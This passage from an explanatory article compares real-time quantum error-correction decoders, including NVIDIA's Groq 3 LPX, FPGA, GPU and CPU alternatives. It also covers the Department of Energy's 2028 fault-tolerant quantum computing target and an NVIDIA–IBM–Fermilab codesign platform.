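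A decoder also has to process rounds at least as fast as they arrive. Some operations, such as the T gate, are "hard" because the machine needs the decoder's answer before it can continue, and new rounds arrive while it waits. If the decoder needs 1.1 microseconds for each one-microsecond round, the delay grows by a factor of about 1.1 with every hard operation. By the hundredth, the wait is almost 14,000 times the normal interval between hard operations. Operators can raise throughput by running more decoders in parallel, but the machine still has to wait for the last answer, a delay called latency. NVIDIA (2026) puts the latency requirement at around 10 microseconds in its technical post on the LPX.

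### What Nvidia ran on Groq 3 LPX

An LPU runs its operations on a fixed schedule, which suits a job that must finish within 10 microseconds. At 1.5 gigahertz, that allows 15,000 clock cycles. Each chip's 500 megabytes of memory can hold the data for several stretches of decoding.

Nvidia used two decoders. Both start with belief propagation, which gives every possible fault a probability and adjusts the probabilities repeatedly until they fit the failed checks. For the surface code, Nvidia combined a version called TCBP with union-find, a method that groups failed checks into clusters and looks for errors that explain each cluster. For the gross code, it used Relay-BP, a version designed to avoid getting stuck, and had it consider bit and phase flips together. An automatic summary at the top of the post compares their speed with three alternatives:

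| Comparison system | Code | Advantage of the LPX |
|---|---|---|
| PyMatching, a widely used decoder, on a CPU | Surface code | More than 10 times as fast |
| Relay-BP on a GPU | Gross code | Less than a hundredth of the latency |
| FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure | Presumably the gross code | 14 times as fast per iteration |

The last row is probably the source of the "nearly 14 times" figure in IT之家's report on the announcement, *英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算* (2026). It is the most demanding comparison, since FPGAs are the usual choice for very fast decoding, but it covers only one pass of the calculation. If the LPX version needed twice as many passes, it would be about seven times as fast overall. The summary gives latency only as "microsecond-level" and has no throughput figure. A laboratory should ask for exact figures for both, including the latency of the slowest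 one in a million answers as well as the average.

The data probably did not come from a quantum computer that was running at the time. NVIDIA says in its post that real-time demonstrations so far have used FPGAs, CPUs and GPUs, which leaves out LPUs. It also labels its diagram of an LPX connected to a quantum processor "a vision". In a real system, the 10 microseconds must also include the time the data takes to travel. A round trip through 100 metres of optical fibre takes one microsecond, not counting delays in the electronics.

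#### Five times the accuracy, a fifth fewer qubits

IT之家 also reports that accuracy improved by up to five times and that a useful quantum computer would need over 20% fewer physical qubits. These claims are consistent if five times the accuracy means a fifth of the logical errors. With *p* at a tenth of the threshold, raising the distance by 2 cuts errors tenfold, so a fivefold cut is equivalent to raising the distance by about 1.4. A machine that would have needed distance 13 could then manage with the equivalent of 11.6, which takes about 20% fewer qubits.

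The saving of "up to" five times is a best case and does not apply to every code. NVIDIA's summary describes the error rates only as "comparable to or better than" those of the best decoders on other hardware. A laboratory that already has an accurate decoder will save fewer qubits, or none.

Flexibility may be the LPX's more lasting advantage. Researchers can try a new decoder by changing the software, according to IT之家, whereas putting one on an FPGA often takes specialist engineers weeks or months.

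### Other fast decoders

*Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Jin, Yelin and Gu, 2026) presents the strongest recent rival to Nvidia's LPX, a neural-network decoder called Rapids that runs on a single FPGA. For a surface code of distance 19, Rapids keeps up with one round per microsecond, has a latency of 20 microseconds and makes 240 times fewer logical errors than existing real-time decoders. On the gross code, it is 16 times as accurate as the real-time Relay decoder. If Nvidia's fivefold gain used the same baseline, Rapids would be about three times as accurate as the LPX, but the baselines may differ. Rapids' latency is twice Nvidia's 10-microsecond requirement, so the LPX could still be the better choice where speed matters most.

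Earlier work had already reduced the times. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) cites two decoders from 2025, an FPGA decoder for the gross code and a GPU decoder with a latency below 63 microseconds. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction's New Supply Chain* that several suppliers now offer hardware with measured latencies.

The best evidence from a working machine concerns a GPU, not an LPU. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes an experiment on Helios, a Quantinuum computer that uses 98 trapped ions (electrically charged atoms) as qubits. An Nvidia GPU decoded the errors while Helios ran a universal set of operations, which includes the hard ones. Nvidia's NVQLink connected the two, according to *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur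 Rehman, 2026). The code stored eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones, but its distance was only 3, so it can reliably correct just one error at a time.

Trapped-ion computers are slow, which makes decoding much easier. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse, 2026) assumes that each round takes 1 to 5 milliseconds, at least 1,000 times as long as in a superconducting computer. In the researchers' benchmarks, one ordinary CPU handled up to 408 logical qubits and a million T gates. Decoding lengthened the calculations by less than 0.3% with very good qubits and less than 12% with qubits five times worse. All three researchers work for IonQ, which makes trapped-ion computers, so they have an interest in this result.

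Neutral-atom computers are similarly slow. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) allows one millisecond for decoding on a GPU and tests this with simulated errors.

| Decoder | Hardware | Time available per round | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Groq 3 LPX | About 1 microsecond for superconducting qubits | Probably not from a running quantum computer |
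| Jin and colleagues | One FPGA | 1 microsecond | Presumably simulated, since distance 19 takes 721 qubits |
| Potter | One Nvidia GPU | Probably milliseconds, as Helios uses ions | From a real machine |
| Ye and colleagues | One CPU | 1 to 5 milliseconds | Benchmarks for an assumed machine |

A laboratory with trapped ions or neutral atoms therefore has little reason to buy an LPX for decoding. One with superconducting qubits should compare the LPX with an FPGA at the same accuracy, including price and engineers' time in the comparison.

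### The Department of Energy's target for 2028

The Department of Energy wants a quantum computer that is useful for science by 2028. U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) describes Quantum Genesis, the programme the department launched on 23 June. The programme includes a competition for systems with logical qubits "in the low hundreds", a centre where scientists can use the machines, and research on applications. The most detailed targets are in the department's May request to companies, which Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Energy Issues RFI for 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer* summarises. The last two rows below are calculated on the assumption that the machine carries out the hard operations one after another.

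| | 2028 | Early to mid-2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | At least 150 to 250 | Over 1,000 |
| Hard operations in one program | At least 100,000 | About 1 billion |
| Total wait at 10 microseconds each | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| Total wait at 1 millisecond each | 100 seconds | 11.6 days |

Very low latency therefore saves little time for the 2028 target. A fast superconducting machine still needs enough throughput to avoid a backlog, and qubits can pick up more errors while they wait. Something like the LPX is much easier to justify for the programs planned for the 2030s.

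The department also asks for at most one error in 100 million operations. A program of 100,000 operations would then fail 0.1% of the time. If those were all hard operations and the program also needed 100 easy ones for each, it would fail about 10% of the time, which is acceptable because scientists can run the program again.

Finding enough good qubits is the larger problem. By the surface-code estimate, reaching that error rate requires a code distance of 15, which means about 67,000 to 112,000 physical qubits for 150 to 250 logical ones. An operation usually lasts many rounds, so the real number would be higher. Other codes could require fewer qubits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s new quantum layer cut Fermilab’s design work*, cites the company Iceberg Quantum's estimate of 150,000 physical qubits for 1,000 logical ones. At that ratio, the 2028 machine would need 22,500 to 37,500. Even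 with 20% fewer, it would need hundreds of times as many as Helios has.

Besides decoding, a company would need:

- a universal set of operations, including a reliable supply of the special states that many designs use up in hard operations
- control electronics and measurements that work for thousands of qubits at once
- software that translates a scientific problem into operations on logical qubits
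- a site with enough power, cooling and floor space.

The competition opened on 17 September and offers up to $215 million to American companies that reach set milestones, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*. The threshold is 100 or more logical qubits, lower than the figure in May, according to Ivezic (2026) in *DOE $215M Q Competition*. The Department of Energy has also named eight scientific problems for judging the machines but has not published benchmarks for them, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*. Without benchmarks, a company could meet the target for logical qubits with a machine that solves none of the eight problems. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* (2026) reports that the department plans a testbed to verify the results.

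### The platform with IBM and Fermilab

Two weeks before the Washington conference, Nvidia announced plans with IBM and Fermilab, a Department of Energy physics laboratory near Chicago. *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a shared platform that places Nvidia's GPU systems next to IBM's quantum computers. Researchers are to use it for "codesign", or developing the quantum hardware, error correction and applications together. For example, before IBM builds a new connection between qubits into a chip, they could test whether it prevents more errors than it causes.

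NVIDIA says its DGX B200 systems, each with eight GPUs, will connect to IBM machines, including ones with the Nighthawk processor. Nighthawk had 120 qubits when IBM introduced it in 2025. One block of the gross code needs 288, so early experiments on a single chip will have to use smaller codes. The partners also plan research on modular computers, which link several chips. Links between chips tend to cause more errors than operations within one, and the decoder has to combine the checks from both chips in time.

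In the same release, Nvidia announced TCBP-JOBS, a decoder that it says is up to 13,000 times as fast as existing methods. That speedup applies to research, not to correcting errors in a running computer. Researchers have to simulate about 10 billion cases to measure an error rate of one in 100 million with any confidence, so a faster decoder can make it practical to run a study that would otherwise take years. Nvidia's paper *TCBP+JOBS* explains that the decoder's first part estimates how likely each fault is, and the second uses those probabilities to guide many searches at once on a GPU. The LPX uses only the first part and replaces the searches with the faster union-find method.

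Researchers can start before the platform is ready by using software that has been available since April. NVIDIA's *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink* (2026) describes the software, which includes a GPU version of Relay-BP and a neural network that simplifies the surface code's errors before PyMatching decodes the rest. Any quantum computer maker that uses NVQLink can connect to the software.
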